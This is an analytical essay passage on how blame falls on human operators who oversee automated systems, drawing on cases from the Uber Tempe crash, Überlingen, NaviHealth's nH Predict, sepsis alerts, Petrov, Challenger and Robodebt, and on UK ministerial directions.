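The main objection to this account is that some operators made mistakes that other competent people would have avoided. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor who arrived more than two hours into the accident had much the same instruments as his colleagues. He suspected the relief valve, and the crew stopped the leak by closing another valve behind it. The BEA studied earlier flights that, like Flight 447, had lost their airspeed readings, and found that those crews had seldom followed the prescribed procedure but had kept control of their aircraft. Frozen tubes and poor training therefore did not make the crash of Flight 447 inevitable.

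Elish partly accepts this, writing that the Air France pilots had enough information to react but that the system had in many ways "disempowered" them from acting on it. Her claim is hard to test because she does not specify how much lost skill or confusing feedback would excuse a pilot.

The control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility help separate her two cases. The operators at Three Mile Island have a good plea of ignorance, because their instruments gave misleading readings about both the water and the valve, and nobody had told them about the Ohio incident. The supervisor's success weakens this plea only slightly, since he had not spent two hours acting on a wrong diagnosis. The Air France pilots have a weaker plea, at least for the first minute, when the stall warning was correctly sounding. Their better excuse is that the airline had not trained them to fly by hand at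 high altitude without reliable speed readings.

An operator who made an avoidable mistake can deserve some blame and still receive far too much, so such mistakes don't refute the idea of a moral crumple zone. But they make the idea harder to apply, because anyone who uses it has to estimate how much the operator could have controlled. When the operator had some control, people can easily disagree about how much.

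### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

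The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

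The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent sudden stops for false alarms and relied on the driver to act in the meantime, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and began to plan a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

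For about a third of the time the car was moving, Vasquez was looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash, and her phone's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel, and Arizona law prohibited drivers from watching video.

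A driver who was watching the road could probably have stopped. The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was 350 feet away when its sensors first detected Herzberg. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g, which gives a braking distance of about 70 feet. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels about another 100 feet, so it needs about 170 feet in total. The operator could therefore have avoided the collision even if she had noticed Herzberg only 2.6 seconds beforehand. Investigators found that the street lighting was good enough and that nothing blocked the operator's view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

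Uber had also removed several safeguards. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but even a less favourable result would suggest the braking was worth having.

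Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but seldom checked the video. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule and fired half of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's video, and she had received a performance award a few months before the crash.

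The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and neglect of automation complacency as contributing factors. Her role is less prominent in the 19 findings, of which two concern her inattention and eleven concern Uber's technology or management, including improvements it made after the crash. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

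The criminal case focused on the driver. Eight days after the crash, a newspaper published the local police chief's preliminary view that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could be charged. In 2019 prosecutors cleared the company of criminal liability, as MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) reported. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. No manager or engineer faced charges. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the death.

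Vasquez fits Elish's definition only in part, because she had a working brake pedal, a clear view and enough time. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But people in the complacency experiments missed faults while doing other tasks the researchers had assigned, whereas she was breaking a rule. It is fair to blame her, but harder to defend prosecuting her alone, since her employer had caught other drivers doing the same thing and had then removed the colleague who might have stopped her.

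### The Benavides verdict

A Florida jury spread the blame more widely in a Tesla case. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S along a two-lane road with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must supervise it, so even the British immunity for a user-in-charge would not cover a driver in McGee's position. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, he dropped his phone, reached down for it and ran a stop sign at 65 mph. The Tesla had detected the stop sign and a parked Chevrolet, but it hit the Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

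McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, and that Tesla's marketing had led drivers to trust the system too much.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed a third, about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

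The jurors held the driver more responsible than the manufacturer, as did participants in survey experiments on drivers who share control with a car. The verdict still required Tesla to pay about $243 million. A jury can therefore blame a careless driver and also hold the company liable, but one verdict does not show how often juries will do so. Companies settle many such lawsuits before trial, usually on private terms.

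Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the case was still pending in July 2026, when business groups filed briefs supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes its brief as opposing a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, and points out that the jury found McGee primarily responsible. If the court removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe about $43 million. If it found that Tesla was not at fault, McGee alone would be legally to blame.

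### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

The operators in these cases had one system to follow or override. On 1 July 2002, the crew of a Russian Tupolev passenger jet received two contradictory directives. The Tupolev and a Boeing cargo plane were at 36,000 feet and on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes.

Each aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and warns the crew. If a collision is close, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. These instructions are called *resolution advisories*. The timings in the table come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

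| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb, but the crew has begun to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
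| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died, many of them children.

A copilot who had no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller then told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. The controller did not know what the TCAS instruction was.

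Either directive alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed away from the Boeing. Without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The danger arose because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The Tupolev's captain therefore could not decide by judging whether the controller or TCAS was generally more reliable, as an overseer with a single doubtful alert might. He needed to know which one the other crew was obeying, and he could have known that only from a rule both crews shared.

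The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. The BFU found incomplete and partly contradictory regulations and manuals on TCAS at every level, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, down to manufacturers and airlines. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, one TCAS guide for pilots called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. FlightGlobal reported that the BFU nonetheless thought the design of TCAS allowed only one response to a resolution advisory, which was to follow it. The crew acted against the logic of the system, but it is much less clear that they broke a rule.

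The BFU listed the crew's descent and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes, and the confused rules and management failures as systemic causes. The controller was working alone at night because his employer, the Swiss company Skyguide, had for years tolerated one controller resting while the other worked. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to telephone Zurich but, according to Aviation Safety Network, could not get through.

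Other countries disputed how much weight individual mistakes deserved. Russia argued that the crew could not follow TCAS once they had descended and heard that the other aircraft was above them. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, objected that some findings could suggest personal fault when the working environment had "conspired against" the people involved.

News coverage of the report also varied. Swissinfo's headline was *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, while FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* identified Skyguide as the most widely criticised party. Elish's argument relies heavily on headlines, and these two headlines about the same findings would support different conclusions.

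In February 2004, three months before the report was published, a man whose wife and children had died in the collision killed the controller, Peter Nielsen, at his home. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide, giving three of them suspended one-year prison sentences and the fourth a fine. It acquitted four other employees. The people punished had organised the work, whereas in Tempe it was the person in the driver's seat. The comparison is limited because nobody can know whether prosecutors would have charged Nielsen if he had lived.

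In November 2003, ICAO changed its rules so that a TCAS resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction, although a pilot may depart from the advisory if following it would be unsafe. Investigators had a warning before Überlingen, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the TCAS advisory. Japan also asked ICAO for a clear rule.

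The new rule changes a pilot's exposure to blame as well as the risk of collision. Before it, a pilot could cite some manual to defend either choice, and a critic could cite one to attack it. Now a pilot who obeys TCAS is well protected if the controller complains, while one who obeys the controller needs a reason. The rule has not eliminated the mistake of following the controller over TCAS. In a near-collision close to Bern in 2011, a crew at first followed TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to an *Aviation Herald* summary of a Swiss investigation, relayed on a pilots' forum by Squawk7777 (2013). Engineers have since made the TCAS software better at reversing its advice when one of the crews is not following it.

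### Why accident reports cannot give a rate of unfair blame

Accident reports are the best evidence of how overseers fail, partly because investigators can test what someone could realistically have done. In 2009, a US Airways jet lost both engines to a flock of birds, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. Pilots in simulators could return to the airport if they turned at once, but the attempt failed when investigators added 35 seconds for the crew to understand the problem and decide. Had they left out that delay, the captain's decision would have looked like a mistake in hindsight.

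Investigations rarely examine decisions that turned out well, as that one did, and this can make operators look more error-prone than they are. Suppose automation hands control to pilots 10,000 times in difficult conditions, and they cope in all but 10 cases, which end in crashes. If the pilots made an error in 8 of those 10, pilot error will appear in 80 percent of the accident reports, even though it led to a crash in fewer than one in a thousand handovers.

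A rate of unfair blame is even harder to obtain because the reports do not measure blame. Under German law, the sole purpose of the BFU's investigations is to prevent accidents. The NTSB does not assign fault either, and plaintiffs cannot use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. To find out who took the blame, a researcher has to look at newspapers, personnel files, settlements and court records, which can conflict about the same person. Press coverage, for example, does not reliably show whether an operator kept her job.

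A further problem is that nobody can calculate a frequency from Elish's cases. She selected well-known accidents to explain an idea, and her subject is public perception of blame, mainly in the United States. A reliable estimate would need a sample of accidents selected without regard to who took the blame. Before learning the outcome of any prosecution or lawsuit, assessors would judge how much each operator could have known and controlled. They would then compare that judgement with the consequences the operator faced. They would still disagree about cases like Vasquez's, where the operator and the company could both have prevented a death.

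## Case reports of employees who departed from directives

Case histories can show what happened to an overseer's career after an override, but often the only account of why the overseer was demoted or dismissed is their own.

### NaviHealth's length-of-stay target

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing home rehabilitation for older Americans with private Medicare plans. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and predicts how long the patient will stay. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, then follow the patient's progress. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that managers were pressing coordinators to keep stays close to the prediction. The Pulitzer Prizes' page about their work, *Finalist*, reproduces the four articles.

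Internal documents that STAT obtained show that coordinators' goal for 2022 was to keep their patients' total days within 3 percent of the predicted total. For 2023 the limit was less than 1 percent. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the 2023 target counted short stays, such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital, and the 2022 document did not mention them. Short stays lower the total, which leaves more room for long ones.

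Even so, the margin was small. One coordinator had 27 patients, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their stays would total 459 days, and a 1 percent margin would allow fewer than five extra days among them. One patient who needed ten more days of intravenous antibiotics would use more than twice that margin, unless others went home early.

NaviHealth did not deny having the target. A spokesperson said it was one of several performance measures, that supervisors looked into the reasons when a coordinator missed it, and that they did not apply it to individual patients. The company described the software as "a guide" to the care a patient might need, and UnitedHealth said it was false that employees had incentives to use a tool to deny care. But an overall target can still influence decisions about individual patients, because every extension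 adds days to the coordinator's figures.

The consequences for coordinators who missed the target are less certain. Former employees said coordinators risked discipline and even dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her caseload and said the company had put her on a performance plan before firing her. It is unclear from her account whether any one of these reasons would have been enough alone. Two other former coordinators described similar pressure but asked STAT not to name them.

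One of Lynch's examples is ambiguous. A 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery could not climb the stairs in his home when his predicted discharge date arrived. A manager told Lynch to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them sitting. She felt terrible asking, but Medicare's rules did not seem to her to support a longer stay.

In messages from 2021, before the press took an interest, coordinators complained that physician reviewers had overruled them and ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that one reviewer wasn't necessarily reading everything the coordinators wrote, and told them to keep documenting their cases. Former employees also told STAT that managers questioned whether people who repeatedly tried to extend care needed retraining. NaviHealth said it was unaware of the complaints about antibiotics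 and that it trained its reviewers to read the whole file.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn declarations filed with it state that coordinators may approve care but only physicians may deny it, and that physicians apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. This account fits poorly with records from 2019, in which a NaviHealth medical director cited the software's prediction of 16.6 days when asserting that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman, no longer qualified for care. However, Walter had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own NaviHealth.

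The coordinators had formal power to approve care, but that does not show they were free to disagree with the prediction. A coordinator who approved a longer stay added days to her own total. If she instead referred the case to a physician, the physician might end the stay, and the refusal would then be the physician's.

Patients and the estates of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but let them argue that the company had broken its insurance contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to produce documents about the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. The order left open whether nH Predict had determined anyone's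 coverage.

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because Georgetown Law's list of filings includes further scheduling orders, the latest from 18 September 2026. The list contains no judgment and no decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action. A victory for the patients would not decide whether Lynch's dismissal was fair, because no employee is a plaintiff.

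Managers could also quickly change how much discretion employees had. Until November 2023, NaviHealth made frontline staff send certain requests for nursing-home care to a physician, including most requests from people who already lived in a nursing home. Then managers told staff to use more of their own judgement. The company attributed the change to an internal review, though it came as federal auditors were preparing to examine insurers' denials. A current employee told STAT that staff were astonished that managers were "just giving us freedom to approve stuff" after such tight restrictions.

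### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Published accounts from hospital nurses are much less thoroughly documented. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert told her that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because it had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a physician approved an override. Beebe said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, and the alert turned out to be mistaken.

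Beebe knew that the patient had leukaemia, which the software apparently did not, but leukaemia also makes infections more likely, so she had a reason for caution. A blood test does little harm compared with missing a case of sepsis, so following the alert was defensible even though she doubted it.

False sepsis alerts can be very common. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues found that only 12 percent of the hospital stays flagged by one model involved sepsis, and that the model missed two thirds of the stays that did. A nurse who dismissed all of that model's alerts would be right about seven times out of eight, but in the remaining case the patient would have a dangerous illness and the record would show that she had dismissed the warning.

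Following an alert can also be dangerous. AI Incident Database's *Nurses* includes a February 2026 entry about St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse there, said a sepsis alert triggered a protocol calling for intravenous fluids for an older patient with a dialysis catheter. People on dialysis often cannot get rid of extra fluid, which can collect in their lungs. Clinicians intervened before the protocol could do harm. The database presents the details as reported, so they rest largely on Hart's word.

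Both accounts are evidence of the position nurses are in, and Beebe's is also evidence of what they fear, but neither documents a hospital punishing a nurse for overriding an alert. Beebe followed the alert, so her case doesn't show what the hospital would have done if she had refused. Under the rule she described, she needed a physician's approval to reject the alert but no approval to follow it.

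Scientific American reports that nurses in California and New York City have demonstrated against unregulated algorithms in hospitals over the past two years. They also objected to hospitals investing in AI while wards remained short of staff. Understaffing makes it harder to override an algorithm, because a nurse with too many patients has little time to find a physician who will approve the override. The proposed Right to Override Act would address part of this problem.

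### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and told his superiors so. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

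In a BBC interview 30 years later, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50 and said he knew he was right only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. Even at those odds, his decision was a good one, because reporting a false attack as real could have started a nuclear war, while dismissing a real attack would have left his commanders with less warning time. But if the missiles had been real, the same decision would have looked like a catastrophic failure of duty.

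Petrov thought that another officer would have reported an attack. He said that he was the only member of his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. Writers disagree about whether he disobeyed orders himself. DePastino, writing for a veterans' organisation, calls his decision a "defiance of protocol". Petrov said he was simply doing his job, which was to judge whether an alarm was genuine.

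Accounts of what happened to Petrov afterwards also conflict. He told the BBC that he received an official reprimand a few days later for mistakes in his logbook, not for his decision. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) gives the same reason. Press reports collected by the National Security Archive add that the military first praised him and then interrogated him repeatedly.

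DePastino goes further, writing that the reprimand sidetracked Petrov's career and that the army moved him to less sensitive work without promoting him. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* also contrasts the good his decision did for humanity with its effect on his career. But Petrov said on another occasion that the army had neither rewarded nor punished him, and he denied that it had forced him out. He later worked at the institute that had developed the warning system, which suggests he was not completely disgraced.

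Petrov's reprimand is better established than its motive or its effect on his career. He may have kept a poor log while managing a possible nuclear attack. His superiors may also have used the log as a pretext because the false alarm embarrassed them. Petrov believed that they could not reward him without blaming the people responsible for the system. To tell these explanations apart, a historian would need to know how the army treated officers who made similar log errors on uneventful nights.

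### Allan McDonald and the Challenger launch

Allan McDonald directed the booster rocket project at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor. According to WABE's *Remembering Allan McDonald*, he was at the Kennedy Space Center in January 1986 to approve or disapprove the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and his job included signing and submitting an official form.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay because they feared that freezing temperatures would damage the rubber seals in the boosters. NASA officials objected. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch* recounts testimony that Thiokol's Jerald Mason then advised his colleague Robert Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his "management hat". The executives reversed the recommendation. McDonald refused to sign the authorisation, so Joseph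 Kilminster, a vice president, signed it at the company's Utah plant. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January, killing its crew of seven.

McDonald's refusal did not stop the launch, but it meant a superior had to sign for the decision himself, much as a written direction would. It also made clear afterwards who had approved the launch and who had not.

McDonald then took a further risk by raising his hand when a NASA official gave a presidential commission an account he considered deceptive. In a recording broadcast by GPB, he recalls telling the commission that Thiokol had advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The chairman, William Rogers, asked him to come forward and repeat it.

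Thiokol demoted McDonald. LAist's *Remembering Allan McDonald* reports that Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, introduced a joint resolution that threatened to bar the company from future NASA contracts because it had punished McDonald and other engineers who spoke freely. In response, Thiokol promoted McDonald to vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints that had failed. The new joints worked when shuttle flights resumed in 1988. McDonald stayed with the company until 2001, according to Michigan Public (2021).

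The sequence of events suggests that testifying put McDonald's job at greater risk than refusing to sign had. This isn't certain, because the explosion came the morning after he refused, leaving Thiokol little time to respond to the refusal alone. The company also demoted some of the people who had approved the launch, so it could have presented his demotion as part of a wider reorganisation. Members of the commission and Congress did not accept that his demotion was innocent, and the company's retreat makes their view more credible.

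The versions of this story from WABE, GPB, LAist and Michigan Public are not independent, because all come from the work of Howard Berkes, an NPR reporter who interviewed McDonald. The U.S. Army's *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster* reports that McDonald disliked the word "whistleblower" and preferred "truth tellers".

His recovery was unusual even within Thiokol. Colleagues shunned Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had also argued against the launch and testified about it, and he left the company. Markey's resolution, which threatened Thiokol's contract, also covered engineers like Boisjoly, but Congress could not as easily make colleagues work with him.

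### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that wrongly accused large numbers of people of owing money to the welfare system. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. A student who received benefits for six months while earning nothing, then earned 13,000 dollars over the next six, would appear to have earned 500 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, and so to have hidden income while receiving benefits. The government then expected the student to disprove the debt.

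In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. Staff who handled individual cases could see that the scheme was producing debts that people did not owe. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, told the Royal Commission into the scheme that she had warned managers about these debts, and in 2017 the head of the department. Her evidence was mainly about superiors who failed to act on warnings, and it does not establish that they punished anyone for raising concerns. The department continued to rely on averaging until late 2019.

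Senior officials faced consequences later, after the Royal Commission reported in 2023. The Australian Public Service Commission examined 16 current and former officials and announced in September 2024 that 12 of them had breached the service's code of conduct, 97 times in total. Two of the 12 were former department heads. The Public Service Commission could penalise current public servants but not those who had left.

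The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and Scott Morrison, a former prime minister who was social services minister when the scheme began. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. According to Curtis in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, it reasoned that it could not impose sanctions and that the Royal Commission had already explored the conduct fully. It had to reconsider after its inspector criticised its head for not withdrawing adequately from the decision despite ties to one of the six.

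In March 2026, NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. NACC's *Monthly update March 2026* (2026) says that there were more than 40 witnesses and that the other four had not been corrupt as the law defines it. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that NACC found one of the two, Department of Human Services general manager Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing a proposal for the cabinet. The other, Department of Social Services deputy secretary Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

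Both findings were about deceiving other officials. They do not mean that carrying out an unlawful scheme is corrupt in itself, so they would not cover a caseworker who sent out averaged debts on instructions. The finding on Morrison depended on what he knew. Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reports that the commission attributed to shortcomings in the departments his failure to realise that his advice was misleading. His plea of ignorance succeeded, but only against a charge of corruption.

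The commission did not refer anyone for prosecution. Key admissions from its investigation were inadmissible in criminal proceedings. The welfare agency had taken 11,500 dollars from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017. She called the commission's outcome "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Withnell had misled his colleagues 11 years earlier and had left his post in 2017. Going along with the scheme had kept officials safe for years, though it did not protect their reputations in the end.

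### Evidence, records and power

The table compares the cases by the overseer's access to the error, the record of the objection and control over the person's career.

| Case | Who could see the error | Record of the objection | Who controlled the career | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviHealth | Coordinators who followed the patients | Case notes and internal messages | Supervisors who tracked length of stay | Lynch's dismissal, for more than one stated reason |
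| Sepsis alerts | Nurses at the bedside | Mainly the nurses' later accounts | Hospital managers | Fear of discipline, but no documented penalty |
| Petrov | Nobody for certain until the missiles failed to arrive | His report to superiors and an incomplete logbook | Military superiors | A reprimand, with disputed effects |
| McDonald | Thiokol's engineers, though they could not prove it | A written recommendation and his refusal to sign | Thiokol's executives, who depended on NASA contracts | Demotion, then promotion |
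| Robodebt | Caseworkers and government lawyers | Legal advice and internal warnings | Senior officials | Ignored warnings, then findings against officials |

In most of these cases, the person who could see the error most clearly had little power, and the people with power over careers relied on summaries. NaviHealth's supervisors could compare coordinators' totals every month, but if a patient went home too early and fell, the harm appeared in a hospital's records, not in those totals. Petrov's superiors, by contrast, learned within the hour that he had been right, but he still received a reprimand.

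Written objections helped only when someone outside the chain of command asked for them. Thiokol's advice against launching in the cold did not stop the launch, but it made McDonald's testimony hard to dismiss. The Robodebt legal advice had little effect until investigators examined it years later. NaviHealth's coordinators kept writing notes for a reviewer who, their supervisor said, might not be reading them. The official reason for Petrov's reprimand was the gaps in his record of the incident.

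McDonald's case differs most clearly from the others in that Congress could threaten Thiokol's income while he still worked there, so it could change what happened to him. The Robodebt inquiries came too late to help staff whose warnings had failed, and the Minnesota court case concerns patients' contracts rather than employees' jobs. Five cases can't prove that outside pressure saves careers, and McDonald also had unusually strong evidence, a national audience and a disaster that proved him right.

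### Cases that never become public

These cases became public for reasons that also affect what they appear to show. Petrov stayed silent for ten years, and DePastino writes that the world learned of the incident only in 1998, from a Soviet general's memoirs. Without those memoirs, his would have been another override that prevented harm without the public knowing. If *Challenger* had landed safely, few people would have heard that one manager refused to sign.

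A hypothetical example shows how much known cases could overstate the rate of punishment. Suppose 1,000 employees override a directive, and their employers punish 50 of them. Ten of the 50 sue or talk to a reporter, while only one of the other 950 has a story dramatic enough to publish. Punishment then appears in 10 of the 11 known cases (91 percent), although employers punished only 5 percent of the employees who overrode the directive.

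Publicized cases can also underrepresent punishment. An employee who overrode a directive and turned out to be wrong is unlikely to be celebrated in an obituary. Others sign confidential settlements or never learn why a promotion went to someone else. Most of STAT's sources spoke anonymously because they feared professional or legal consequences, which suggests that others said nothing.

Cases of quiet compliance are even harder to find. A coordinator who met NaviHealth's target by never requesting an extension had no dispute to report, whether or not her patients were ready to leave. The same is true of a nurse who follows a false alert and draws blood unnecessarily. Compliance usually becomes a case only when the harm is very large, as with Robodebt.

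Personnel files leave out much of what a researcher would need. Julie Karger, a human resources director, said in a declaration supporting UnitedHealth Group's filing that the company's personnel records generally omit informal reprimands and the reasons for a dismissal. A code may record only that someone's departure was "voluntary" or "involuntary". She was arguing that a search would be burdensome and possibly futile. The company therefore had an interest in this description, but such records are common enough to make it believable.

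The documents that the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce could be more informative, because they cover coordinators who never complained as well as those who did. With length-of-stay figures and dismissal records for the whole group, an analyst could compare coordinators who missed the target with those who met it, adjusting for caseload and late paperwork. If those who missed it lost their jobs more often, that would support Lynch's explanation of her dismissal in a way that individual interviews could not.

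## Written acknowledgements of responsibility

Allan McDonald's refusal to sign the *Challenger* authorisation made clear who had approved the launch, but it protected him only after outsiders investigated. Some governments and professions have rules that give an objection a defined effect as soon as someone makes it. Most of these rules protect an overseer who objects and then complies, but few protect one who refuses.

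### Ministerial directions in the United Kingdom

The most senior official in a British government department, the permanent secretary, is normally also its *accounting officer*, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the government's rulebook on spending, accounting officers must check significant proposals against four standards:

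- *Regularity:* the spending has a legal basis, Parliament's authority and room in the budget.
- *Propriety:* it meets the standards of public conduct that Parliament expects.
- *Value for money:* it is good value for the public purse as a whole, compared with the alternatives or with doing nothing.
- *Feasibility:* the department can carry it out accurately and on time with the resources it has.

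If a proposal fails one of these standards and cannot be modified to meet it, but the minister still wants to go ahead, the accounting officer must ask for a *ministerial direction*, a formal written order to proceed. The officer must then carry out the direction "without further ado" and promptly send both the request and the direction to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the head of the National Audit Office and others. The officer also publishes both documents, unless the public interest requires confidentiality.

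Durrant (2021), of the Institute for Government, a think tank, explains that the minister then becomes accountable for the decision in place of the official. Peter Riddell, from the same institute, told the trade magazine Civil Service World that a direction is "protection for them when they appear in front of a [select] committee". Prospect's *No minister what ministerial directions tell us about how government works* calls this protection "cover". This is the same kind of cover that bail judges have, except that the official has said in advance what is wrong with the order. It does not protect an official who refuses to carry out the order.

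Catherine Little (2026), the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, used the procedure on 16 February 2026, after the prime minister asked her to approve a severance package for Sir Chris Wormald, who was stepping down as Cabinet Secretary. She accepted that the payment was regular and feasible. She asked for a direction on propriety because the Cabinet Secretary manages permanent secretaries, which gave her at least an apparent conflict of interest. She also asked for one on value for money because the offer exceeded Wormald's contractual entitlement and she could not establish in the time available whether it was worth paying. Starmer (2026) replied the same day that the payment was in the public interest and directed her to proceed.

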